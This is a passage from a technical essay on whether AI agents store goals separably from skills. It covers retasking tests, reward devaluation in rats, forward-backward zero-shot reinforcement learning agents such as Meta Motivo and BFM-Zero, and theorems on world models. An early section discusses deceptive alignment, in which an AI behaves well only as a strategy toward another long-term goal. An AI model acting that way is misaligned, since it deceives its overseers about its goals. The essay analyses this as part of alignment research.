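The sceptic has a further argument that applies even to minds whose goals are cleanly separated from their abilities. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a compassionate animal rights advocate who wants the wages to give to animal charities. Fred loves doing the work efficiently and cares about nothing else in the job. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down and distract him. Bob's values show in his work because they are mixed with his abilities.

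If Bob could keep his values entirely separate from his skills, his work would look just like Fred's. This is a problem for the hopeful reading, because the more separable an agent's goals are from its skills, the less its competence at a task reveals about which goals it has. The same skills would work equally well whether the agent did the task for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses "deceptive alignment" for the extreme case, in which a system behaves well in the short term purely as a strategy for reaching some other long-term goal. The essay casts doubt on the standard arguments that training will produce such systems, but a high success rate on new goals would not be evidence that a system isn't deceptively aligned.

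### What one success does to the odds

Successful retasking is some evidence about an agent's internals. How much it should change our beliefs depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts that success than its rival does. An invented example shows which hypotheses gain support.

Take two accounts of the robot. On one, it stores the ordered shelf as a separable goal, which a general planner reads. On the other, it has a large collection of separate skills, each covering some of the shelves. An engineer starts out thinking the separate-skills account three times as likely, so her prior odds are 1:3. She judges that the robot would reach shelf 41 with probability 0.9 if its goal is separable, and 0.6 if it relies on separate skills, since neighbouring skills often stretch to a new shelf. The robot reaches shelf 41. Her new odds are

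(1 × 0.9) : (3 × 0.6) = 0.9 : 1.8 = 1 : 2.

Her probability that the goal is separable has gone from 25% to 33%. That is a real update, though a modest one.

Suppose she thinks the chance of editing out the liking for keys without damaging anything else is 0.3 on either account, because keys are not part of the order and she has no idea where the liking for them is stored. Her overall probability of success was 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.3 before the test, and it is 0.33 × 0.3 + 0.67 × 0.3 = 0.3 after it. If the robot passed a harder test by reaching a shelf that separate skills would reach only one time in ten, the odds for a separable goal would rise from 1:3 to 3:1, but the probability of a successful key edit would still be 0.3.

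This argument depends on whether editability is independent of how the robot stores its orders. An optimist could fairly say that it isn't. A network that has learned one format for goals might store its other preferences in the same format, so that the planner finds the value of shelf 41 and the value of a key in the same place. If this persuades the engineer, she might put the chance of a clean edit at 0.6 if the goal is separable and 0.2 if it isn't. The test then raises her overall probability of a clean edit from 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30 to about 0.33. That increase of three percentage points depends entirely on her assumption about shared formats, which the trip to shelf 41 did not test.

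Ten successes give her less evidence than multiplying their separate updates would suggest, because the successes aren't independent on each account. If each success multiplies the odds by 1.5, ten independent ones would multiply them by about 58, taking her from 1:3 to roughly 19:1. But if the robot's separate skills stretch to shelf 41, they very probably stretch to shelf 42 as well, so the second success adds little evidence.

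### Whether obeying the order is itself the motivation

Those who hope to align agents by editing their goals have a good reply. If training rewarded an agent only for pursuing g, the only lasting tendency it learned may have been to pursue g, whatever g is. Obedience would then be the learned motivation, and success with new orders would be direct evidence about it. This could also answer Shah's question about why training had not already hardwired something at the top of the system. Perhaps it had hardwired "do what the order specifies".

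This is a coherent motivation for an agent. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a similar one in a "corrigibly aligned" system, which values whatever people value. The paper compares such a system to ideally pious Christians, who want whatever God wants and know that they understand it imperfectly.

An agent rewarded only for g may not be motivated only by g. The key robot's reward depended only on the order, but the robot still had a second motive. Training for g alone makes obedience a likely motive but doesn't rule out others.

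Success on new orders is also weak evidence that a robot is motivated purely by obedience rather than by a similar goal. It would drive to shelf 41 whether it had learned to "reach the ordered shelf", "reach the ordered shelf and pick up keys" or "stop wherever the position reading matches the order". A tester could distinguish these goals by putting the battery-limited robot between the shelf and the box of keys, or by moving shelf 41 without updating its coordinates. She could also send a blank order. A robot that cares only about obeying orders would then have no reason to go anywhere, so if it drives to the nearest key every time, something else in its weights is steering it. One such trip would prove little, because a network can do almost anything when its input is unlike what it saw in training. A consistent preference for keys across many layouts would be stronger evidence.

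If the robot passes all these tests and obedience really is its only motivation, retasking has shown that obedience works for many values of g, but nobody has yet changed the obedience itself. If the owners wanted the robot to refuse orders sent from a stolen terminal, or to care about the safety of people in the aisles whatever the order, they would need different weights and would again be guessing about θ′. This hardly matters to owners who are content with obedience, and the result is good news for any plan that leaves the network alone and chooses its goal input carefully. Wentworth's plan, however, would overwrite whatever motivation is at the top, so anyone using it needs to know how the agent responds to that change.

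### Changing what an outcome is worth

Reward devaluation, a test that Abel and Ho trace to Dickinson's 1985 work, comes closer to testing learned motivation. It changes how much an animal values an outcome without giving the animal a new instruction.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the first experiment, which Adams and Dickinson reported in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired eating the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, until they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections at separate times. All the rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced pellets. The rats that associated the pellets with illness pressed less than the comparison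 group.

Withholding the pellets is essential to the design. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, points out that the rats never experienced a press followed by a pellet they disliked. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are now bad. A rat pressing out of habit keeps pressing, even though it would refuse the pellet if it got one.

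The same test would work on the robot. Engineers could put it in a side room with some keys and penalise it for each one it picked up, until a key was worth nothing to it. Then they would return it to the aisles with the usual orders and no further feedback. With a key worth 0, the direct route scores 4 and the route past the key scores 3, so a robot that plans by current values should drive straight to shelf 41. It should switch to the direct route as soon as a key is worth less than 1. If it still takes the route past the key, its detour doesn't depend on what keys are worth to it.

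The side room changes the robot's weights, so this test is no longer retasking. It shows how the robot behaves under the same order after something in its weights has changed, which the retasking test does not. If the robot passes, it has a value for keys that its route-finding uses. That is good news for anyone trying to edit the robot's goals, though they still have to find that value.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a test like this for AI agents. The experimenter can devalue an outcome by setting its reward to zero in a separate, unannounced phase, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. Telling the agent is much closer to retasking, since both work through the agent's input. They cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps that shows why this difference matters. One group of people learned to fear a face by getting a shock after seeing it, another by watching somebody else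 get one, and a third only by hearing that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted with equal fear when the face was plainly visible. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, only the people who had been shocked or had watched someone else get shocked still responded.

The result of a devaluation test can depend on the amount of training and on how predictable the reward is. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* summarises many studies in which rats were sensitive to devaluation after moderate training but insensitive after extensive training. In work from Bouton's laboratory, rats that earned pellets on only half of the occasions when a tone sounded were still sensitive after about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas rats that could earn a pellet every time formed a habit. In people, according to Schulz and Scheuber, de Wit and colleagues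 tried five times to produce habits by overtraining and failed each time. A robot's result at one point in training may therefore not hold at another.

Habits can also hide a goal without removing it. Bouton reviews evidence that an unexpected reward, or a move to a different place, can make a rat that was acting out of habit goal-directed again. Similarly, a robot that swerved towards keys by reflex in the warehouse could pursue them as a goal in a different place.

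A new value also doesn't always affect everything an animal does. In the 2005 study, Balleine and colleagues taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. After a single bout of illness, the rats did the second action less often but the first just as often. In another experiment, the first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. An edit to the value of keys could fail in the same way, with the robot keeping its gripper open but still making the detour.

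Researchers got a similar result from a machine version of the test. In 2020, Van Seijen and colleagues introduced the Local Change Adaptation setup, or LoCA, which Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). The agent learns an environment with two exits, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. The better exit's reward then drops to 1, and for a while the agent starts every attempt in a small zone around that exit, which it can leave only by finishing the attempt. It can learn about the lower reward only there. Afterwards, it should head for the other exit from almost any starting point. Unlike a retasked robot, it gets no explicit signal that anything has changed, as a follow-up paper, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), notes.

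PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models, adapted poorly, as MuZero, which also uses a learned model, had in the earlier study. All three are old, and the reasons for failure are more useful than the scores. Wan and colleagues built three simple planners that did about equally well on the original payments, but only one switched exits when the payments changed. One of the other two updated its estimate of a place's value only while it was there, so its estimates for places it didn't revisit stayed the same. The other had a world model that predicted two steps ahead from the current action alone. Those predictions depended on the agent continuing to behave as it had under the old payments, so the world model contained part of the old goal. Changing only the agent's reward would have left that part in place.

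Designers can avoid this by building the separation in. In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026), the agent keeps a small set of reward weights apart from its knowledge of a maze. When the rewarded location moved, the agent relearned only those weights, by linear regression. Its return dropped briefly, then recovered and levelled off slightly below the best possible. The return of a DQN, a standard design that mixes the maze's layout and the reward in a single network, fell sharply each time the location moved.

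For a network that nobody designed that way, Schulz and Scheuber warn that behaviour in a devaluation test "constrains little", because an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways. An agent that keeps working for an outcome that has lost its value may have a strong habit or a poor record of which action leads to which outcome. They propose silencing the pathway that links cues directly to responses and checking whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome's value again. This is possible only if the agent's habits and its goal-directed machinery are separate enough to tell apart.

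## How agents follow reward functions they were never trained on

Zero-shot reinforcement learning separates reward from knowledge, as the grid-cell agent does, but removes the need for relearning. Researchers train an agent without rewards, on records of what happened as something moved around an environment. Later they give it a reward function, which it has to follow immediately, with no further learning or planning.

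These agents accept a wider range of goals than the warehouse robot, which can only go to places. A reward function can also express "fetch this object while avoiding that area", as Touati, Rapin and Ollivier put it in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2023). These agents are the best examples of retasking in reinforcement learning, and their mathematics shows exactly where the goal enters.

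### Where a policy leads, and what that is worth

Most reinforcement learning methods judge an action by its value, the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. If an agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π, the value is

Q(s, a) = E[r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …],

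where s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the states it passes through, r(s) is the reward in state s, and E is the average over chance.

The expected reward at any one step is the probability of being in each state, times the reward there, added up over all states. Collecting the terms that concern the same state s′ gives

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′,

where M(s, a, s′) = Pr(s₁ = s′) + γ Pr(s₂ = s′) + γ² Pr(s₃ = s′) + …

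The successor measure, M, records how often and how soon the policy will bring the agent to each state. If γ is 0.9 and the robot is certain to pass shelf 17 on its third step and never return, M for shelf 17 is 0.9² = 0.81, so a reward of 10 there is worth 8.1 now. When the owner moves the reward to another shelf, r changes but M stays the same.

This is enough to evaluate a policy on any reward, but not to find the best policy. If a robot always drives to shelf 17, its M can be used to calculate that it would earn nothing from a reward at shelf 41, but not to work out how to get there. That requires the M of a policy that goes to shelf 41. Touati and colleagues point out that zero-shot retasking would be easy if practicality didn't matter, because one could list every possible reward up to some precision and learn a policy for each in advance. But even a single policy's M is large. In a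 warehouse with 1,000 positions and four actions, it has four million entries, and a robot body with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states.

### One vector for the goal

Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, compress M and use a vector z to label a whole family of policies. The method trains two networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and z, and returns d numbers that summarise where the action leads. The backward network B takes a state and returns d numbers that describe it as a destination. Training pushes them towards

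M(s, a, s′) ≈ (F(s, a, z) · B(s′)) ρ(s′),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ρ(s′) is how common the state s′ is in the training data. Putting this into the formula for value gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′).

The sum on the right is the average of B(s)r(s) over the states in the data. This list of d numbers is all the information the agent receives about the reward. The method uses it as z, so that Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z. To compute z, someone only has to score a sample of states. To send the agent to a particular state g, they can set z to B(g).

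The same z also selects the policy. In each state, π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z, while F describes where π_z leads. Because F and π_z depend on each other, training adjusts them together. It draws a random z and applies a consistency rule to recorded moves. The rule is that the states an agent will reach are its next state plus, at a discount, the states it will reach from there. Training uses no rewards from real tasks.

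Suppose a robot at a junction can take one of two actions, and d is 2. B is (1, 0) for every state in the east bay and (0, 1) for every state in the west bay, and half the sampled states are in each bay. If the reward is 1 in the east bay and 0 in the west bay, z is ½ × 1 × (1, 0) + ½ × 0 × (0, 1) = (0.5, 0). In convenient units, F is (0.9, 0.1) for action a₁, which leads mostly east, and (0.2, 0.8) for action a₂, which leads mostly west.

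| Where the reward is | z | F(a₁) · z | F(a₂) · z | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East bay | (0.5, 0) | 0.45 | 0.10 | a₁ |
| West bay | (0, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.40 | a₂ |

The robot reverses its choice even though no weight has changed. For simplicity, the example uses the same F for every z. In a real model, F also varies with z, because where an action leads depends on what the agent does afterwards.

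A robot with continuous movements can't compare every possible action, so designers train a third network, the actor, to output a good action directly from s and z. Once z is computed, only the actor needs to run. The actor is an ordinary network that serves as a goal-conditioned policy, with z as the goal input in place of the shelf coordinates.

The agent also does no searching when it acts, because training has already summarised the long-run consequences of each policy. These agents pursue a very wide range of supplied goals by reacting quickly to s and z, which is a problem for Wentworth's inference from Benito's versatility to the presence of a planner. One could call F a planner that did its planning in advance, but the actor runs no search that an editor could retarget.

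During training, the agent practises on generated rewards, one for each random z. A new reward function is converted into a z, which usually falls in a region the agent has already practised on, even though the reward itself is new. The choice of practice rewards also affects performance. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most random z's reward behaviour that the agent's body and surroundings don't allow, so all policies look about equally bad and the agent learns little from comparing them. When they drew z from behaviour in the training data instead, performance on new rewards rose by 20% on average.

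### From simulated walkers to a real humanoid

Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic test. They compared forward-backward representations with ten related methods on 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. Each method trained without rewards on an existing set of recorded movements, and the researchers repeated the experiment on up to three such sets with ten random seeds. After training, they specified each task by giving the method 10,000 scored states or, in the maze, the target. They measured the results against TD3, a standard algorithm trained separately for each task on the same recordings with the rewards included. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's score on average and 85% on the best set of recordings. The next-best method reached 74%. The environments were small and deterministic, and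 the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Researchers have since scaled the method up and call the resulting agents behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such a model as an agent that trains without rewards in a fixed environment and can then immediately produce near-optimal policies for a broad family of rewards. The best-known is Meta Motivo, which Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained to control a simulated human body (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). The body's state consists of 358 numbers and each action of 69. Training combined practice in the simulator with about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people, without labels for what they were trying to do.

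The researchers gave the finished model 45 reward functions, 50 body poses to reach, and recorded motions to copy. They compared it with controllers they had trained from scratch for each reward, pose or motion.

| Task | Meta Motivo, no further training | Controllers trained for that task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Following a reward (average return) | 152 | 250 |
| Reaching a pose (success rate) | 48% | 98% |
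| Copying a motion held back from training (success rate) | 83% | 94% |

Meta Motivo earned 61% as much reward as the specialists, and across all its measures it averaged 73%. A larger version with 288 million parameters raised the reward figure to 72%. But fifty people who watched clips of both kinds of controller judged that the two solved the reward tasks about equally often. A planner given ideal conditions earned about 18% more reward than Meta Motivo, but took at least 30 minutes for a 300-step episode, compared with Meta Motivo's 12 seconds. In this setting, the difference somewhat supports Shah's old doubt that search could compete with learned shortcuts on speed.

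In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a physical robot. They trained one policy in simulation and ran it, without further training, on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. By changing only z, they had it track dances and walks, settle into poses, and follow rewards for speed, arm height and crouching. Adding two rewards together produced combined behaviour, such as walking backwards with raised arms. The results on the physical robot are demonstrations on a few selected tasks, and the measurements come from simulation. There, the deployable policy scored 26% lower on rewards than an idealised version that could see the robot's full state and faced no random changes in physics. The loss for copying motions was only about 2%, and following rewards was the most fragile of the three skills.

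In another test, the robot stood on one leg with an extra 4 kg fixed to its torso and toppled into a collision within five seconds. An optimiser then tried different values of z in the simulator and found one that kept the robot balanced for over 15 seconds, without changing the network's weights. This is only loosely zero-shot retasking, because the system needed practice attempts to find that z.

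Neither Meta Motivo nor BFM-Zero can perceive its surroundings. *P-BFM* (2026) adds perception to the actor and leaves z to specify the intended behaviour, so the same z can produce different footwork on different ground. As with the warehouse robot's map and coordinates, the request stays separate from the facts needed to carry it out.

### Errors in translating the reward

Turning a reward function into z relies on B, which is learned, so errors in B can make an agent competently pursue the wrong goal. The configurator in LeCun's earlier design posed the same risk. Jeen demonstrated a simple version of this failure by adding noise to the observations that B received, which made the agent misidentify its task.

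The usual way to find z is least squares, which picks the z whose reconstructed reward is closest to the real one on average over the sampled states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when only a few states carry a high reward, this can produce a good average fit that is wrong on those states. The paper also proves that the value lost is at most the largest error in the reconstructed reward multiplied by how far the resulting policy's successor measure departs from the ideal one. Least squares addresses only the reward error.

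Their remedy starts from the least-squares z and adjusts it so that high-reward states stand out from low-reward ones, without straying too far from the original. On a set of navigation and manipulation tasks, this raised the average success rate of forward-backward representations from 40.8% to 44.8%, and that of a newer kind of learned features from 32.6% to 45.3%. With the features behind Meta Motivo, it improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. The policies' weights did not change, so the agents were already capable of the better behaviour, but the original z had not elicited it. Retasking can therefore fail because the goal was poorly translated into z, even when the agent is able to do the task. More than half of attempts at the navigation and manipulation tasks still failed after the adjustment.

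Often nobody can score a sample of states beforehand, for instance when the reward is a person's reaction. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, let the agent try out different values of z, favouring those likely to yield either high reward or new information, and update its estimate after every step. They have tested this only on a 9×9 grid. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) also estimates z while the agent acts. In both cases the agent learns what its task is while its weights stay fixed.

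### Rewards that the features cannot express

The agent can exactly follow only rewards that are weighted sums of its d learned features. The set of these rewards is called the span of the features. Better translation doesn't help with a reward outside the span, because no z can represent it. The guarantee for forward-backward representations covers any reward if F and B reproduce M perfectly, but Touati and colleagues explain that a perfect fit in a continuous environment would need infinitely many features. With a finite number, the guarantee holds only within the span.

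The junction example shows what happens outside it. Suppose there is also a doorway between the bays, and B represents it as (0.5, 0.5), halfway between east and west. A reward for waiting in the doorway and a reward given equally in both bays both produce a z in the direction (1, 1). For z = (1, 1), a₁ scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and a₂ scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer either, even if one of them leads to the doorway. The robot would need another feature to tell the doorway from the bays.

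A few well-chosen features can be enough for many goals. Touati and colleagues give the example of an agent on a ring of n positions. Two features, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle round the ring, are enough for it to reach any position, so it doesn't need a separate feature for each one. Poor features fail even when they describe the state perfectly. In a flat maze, an agent's coordinates (x, y) give its exact location, but a weighted sum of x and y can only reward going further in some direction, not stopping at a point in the middle.

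Adding features does not reliably solve the problem either. Tu and colleagues trained one model with different numbers of features on an ant-shaped robot in a maze. When they used least squares to find z, the success rate was 74% with 50 features and 9% with 500. With their own method of finding z, it stayed between 80% and 88% from 25 to 1,000 features, so much of the drop came from how least squares translated the reward function into z.

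Researchers understand fairly well what an agent does when its features can't express the reward it is given. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that, for methods of this kind, the best policy on average is to act optimally for the nearest reward the features can express, if rewards are random with no structure from one state to the next. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) gives the matching guarantee for rewards the features can express. Human wishes do have structure, so a result averaged over random rewards is little comfort. If an owner asks a robot to fetch an object while avoiding an area, and the features can't mark out the area, the robot gets only the first half of the request and carries it out well. The owner would see a competent agent and might not notice that it was pursuing a different reward.

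It is also unclear how well one set of features can serve every reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler variant, which learns which states the behaviour in the data leads to and derives policies from that, instead of learning which states a whole family of policies leads to.

### A preference that stays when the goal changes

Meta Motivo's training had a second ingredient. In plain forward-backward training, the actor learns to choose actions with a high F(s, a, z) · z. Meta Motivo's actor learned to maximise

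F(s, a, z) · z + α Q_human(s, a, z).

The second term comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the motion-capture recordings from the simulated body's movements. The actor earns more when the discriminator can't tell them apart, and α sets how much this counts. When Tirinzoni and colleagues ran the same method with the same settings but without this term, the agent earned about a tenth of the specialists' reward and reached none of the 50 poses. It learned little more than how to stand up roughly, and couldn't stay up.

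The second term visibly affects how the body moves. The judges found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like than the specialists' in 83% of the reward comparisons, and the specialists' more human-like in 4%. Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested deliberately vague rewards. One was for moving fast in any direction, and the body ran forwards, although running backwards or sideways at the same speed would have earned just as much. They think this is probably because most running in the recordings is forwards. Another was for standing with the right foot above a modest height, and the body lifted its foot only moderately, although lifting it very high would also have satisfied the reward.

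Tirinzoni and colleagues present this human bias as an advantage. It could also be interpreted, though they don't do so themselves, as a small working example of a learned preference alongside a swappable goal. On that interpretation, z is the goal and the pull towards human movement is the preference. An operator can replace z as often as they like, but every policy they can select was trained with the term that creates this pull.

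Meta Motivo differs from the warehouse robot in several ways. In the warehouse formula, a key was worth 2 whatever the order. In Meta Motivo, the second term always applies, but what it favours varies with z, because the discriminator compares each policy with recordings that have a similar z. The designers also added this term deliberately, whereas the robot's preference for keys was an accident of training. And a body that moves like a person may just have a limited repertoire, without favouring anything. Tirinzoni and colleagues did not run the kind of test that distinguishes a goal from a habit.

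The forward run is limited evidence that the bias lies in the weights, because the bias could have entered through z. To compute z, the researchers average B(s)r(s) over states from the training data. If most of the fast states in that data are forward runs, z will point towards forward running before the actor does anything. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in BFM-Zero, where computing z from different samples of states for the same arm-raising reward produced visibly different behaviour. The human judges' verdict, which covers all 45 rewards, is better evidence that the bias lies in the weights.

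Another sign is that the agent fails at some goals even when its input specifies them directly. For a target pose, that input, z, is B of the pose. Meta Motivo never succeeded in lying on its side, sitting with its hands behind it, or holding a push-up, while specialist controllers reached each of these poses every time. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that the model struggles with movements very different from its training recordings, especially on the ground. Calling this a missing skill or a dispreference is partly a choice of wording, since the training signal that made the model good at walking also steered it away from the floor.

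The two terms were separate in the training objective, where setting α to zero would have been trivial. The finished actor is a single network trained on both, so removing Meta Motivo's human bias would require retraining it without the term that causes it. The run without that term suggests that the retrained model might lose most of its competence as well. Carlsmith's Bob and Fred had values that were mixed with their skills to different degrees, and Meta Motivo is closer to Bob, whose values were more mixed.

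A tendency that persists through every change of goal can also be useful. The training objective for BFM-Zero's actor has a third term, which penalises movements that could damage the robot, such as driving a joint to its limit. Li and colleagues would not want an operator to be able to cancel the effect of that penalty with a new z. When they asked the robot to hold a pose with its arms stretched out and then dragged it to the ground, it got up naturally and returned to the pose, although z described only the pose. They credit the style of its recovery largely to its training, including the reward for human-like movement. Alignment researchers hope for a similar but broader disposition that no instruction overrides, though it would have to be the right one and someone would have to know that the agent had it.

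### A slot that training built

Forward-backward agents are clear evidence that a neural network can have a swappable goal and competently pursue thousands of different ones. They can do this because their designers gave the network an input for z, derived the mathematics that connects z to rewards, and varied z throughout training. Planners with an explicit cost function also have a place for the goal because their designers built one. The success of forward-backward agents therefore gives little reason to expect that a network trained on a fixed objective, or one that acquired other preferences during training, keeps those preferences in a similar place. Whether an agent must at least model its world to succeed at a broad range of goals is a separate question that theorems can address.

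The obstacle to locking in one good goal input is that current models of this kind are far from able to express a goal such as "do what the clerks intend." Meta Motivo's reward functions are about the position and movement of one body. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that it can't navigate or handle objects, because its state doesn't include the information those tasks need. The state doesn't include information about clerks either.

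## What success at many goals shows about the agent's inside

A robot that can carry out almost any order must know something about its warehouse, but AI researchers have long disputed whether it needs a detailed model of how the warehouse works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that well-built reactions can produce intelligent behaviour without an internal copy of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that Brooks's claim fails for any agent that succeeds at enough long tasks. An outsider can recover an accurate model of the environment from such an agent's choices, without looking at its network.

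### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

In the proof by Richens and colleagues, a world model is a set of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, with a known limit on the error. This definition is narrow. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term loosely, for anything from a predictor of the next state to a system that generates observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues also assume that the environment has finitely many states, that these probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it sees the whole state.

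The agent is a goal-conditioned policy whose goals can be more complex than shelf coordinates. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For a failure rate δ, the agent's chance of success on every goal up to depth n must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.5 and the best possible robot would complete an order 80% of the time, this robot must complete it at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained, or about whether its preferences are rational.

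Suppose a swing door into aisle 6 sometimes sticks, and a tester wants to know P, the chance that one push gets the robot through. She orders the robot either to turn left and then get through on at most k of 50 pushes, or to turn right and then get through on more than k of 50. The robot can't control whether the door sticks, so its only real decision is which way to turn, which amounts to a bet on how often it will get through. If P is 0.5, the odds are as follows.

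| k | Chance of getting through at most k times | Chance of getting through more than k times | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 90% | Right |
| 24 | 44% | 56% | Right |
| 25 | 56% | 44% | Left |
| 30 | 94% | 6% | Left |

The tester raises k from 0 to 50 and notes the value at which the robot changes its turn. A robot with δ = 0 changes at k = 25, so she gets the right answer, 25/50 = 0.5, without having to watch it push the door. A robot with δ = 0.5 may take a bet that is only half as good as the other one, so it could change anywhere from k = 23 to k = 27, putting her estimate between 0.46 and 0.54.

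Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each push takes two subgoals: reaching the door and pushing it, then ending up on the required side. The first turn adds one more, so fifty pushes make a goal of depth n = 101. For P = 0.5, the limit is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, when δ = 0, and √(0.5/50) = 0.10 when δ = 0.5. These limits are looser than the figures in the example because the formula has to hold for every P, n and δ. The tester recovers a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

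Since n is in the denominator, the limit on the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer, for any fixed failure rate δ below 1. So even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must know its environment accurately if its success rate is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible agent's. Rare events are an exception. If a push jams the door completely once in a thousand tries, the limit on the error at depth 101 is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent. That is more than four times the probability of a jam, so the robot needn't know that jams happen.

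When n = 1, n − 1 is zero and the formula gives no limit. "Go to shelf 41" has one subgoal, so this case applies to a robot that is told which shelf to reach. Even if the robot passes the impressive retasking test of reaching every shelf in the warehouse, the theorem guarantees nothing about what it knows.

Richens and colleagues also prove that agents whose goals all concern the next step don't need a world model. Such an agent has to know which action gives the best chance of success, but not how good that chance is. If pushing, waiting and reversing were all equally likely to put the robot in aisle 6, any of them would be an optimal choice, whether the chance was 1% or 99%. So no procedure could estimate P, even roughly, from the agent's choices.

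An agent with a single long-term goal falls between these cases. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), if an observer starts by treating every possible environment as equally likely, learning the best policy for one reward gives them exactly as many bits about the environment as the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For a warehouse with 1,000 positions and four actions, this is 2,000 bits, or two per position, just enough to specify the best action there. A full world model of that warehouse would have four million probabilities. Success at many long goals is evidence of far more knowledge than success at one.

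### Testing the procedure, and loosening its assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of several levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With queries up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Queries deeper than 200 hardly reduced the error, probably because the remaining errors came from the agents themselves.

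Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error still shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. That is encouraging, because real agents also do well at some goals and fail at others. But each agent in the experiment was built to estimate the transition probabilities from its experience and plan from those estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the queries can recover a world model from an agent that certainly has one. An agent trained without an explicit model would have been a harder and more informative test.

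The theorem's assumptions of full observation and a policy that never randomises are restrictive too. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both but requires δ below 0.5. Otherwise, a robot could choose its first turn by tossing a fair coin every time and always have at least half the best chance of success, and the tester would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The tester needs only orders with two branches, such as "get through three times running, or fail to get through five times running", and the error then falls faster as the goals get longer.

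Cifuentes discusses an odd consequence of extending the theorem to partly observed settings. Suppose the robot's camera is broken and every place looks the same. The theorem still holds. None of the goals has a deadline, so the best the robot can do is make its first turn and then drive around at random, and it will eventually push the door 50 times. It needs to know P to make the first turn well, but it needs no other knowledge of the warehouse, and it will never find out whether it succeeded. If the orders referred to what the camera shows, the robot wouldn't need to know even P. Cifuentes adds that penalising slowness might make the result false. In this setting, the theorem requires the agent to know only a set of numbers that it uses for one decision, not a map that it consults as it goes.

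Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take a different approach for environments that the agent observes only partially (POMDPs). They assume that the tester can reset the environment and so put the agent through the same history many times. Under this assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its own observations. The result holds even if the resets are only approximate.

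Few retasking tests include orders like these. The forward-backward agents accept thousands of goals, but their rewards depend only on the current state, and no such reward can express "more than 25 times out of 50". So, strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply even to the best examples of retasking in reinforcement learning.

### What the theorem leaves open

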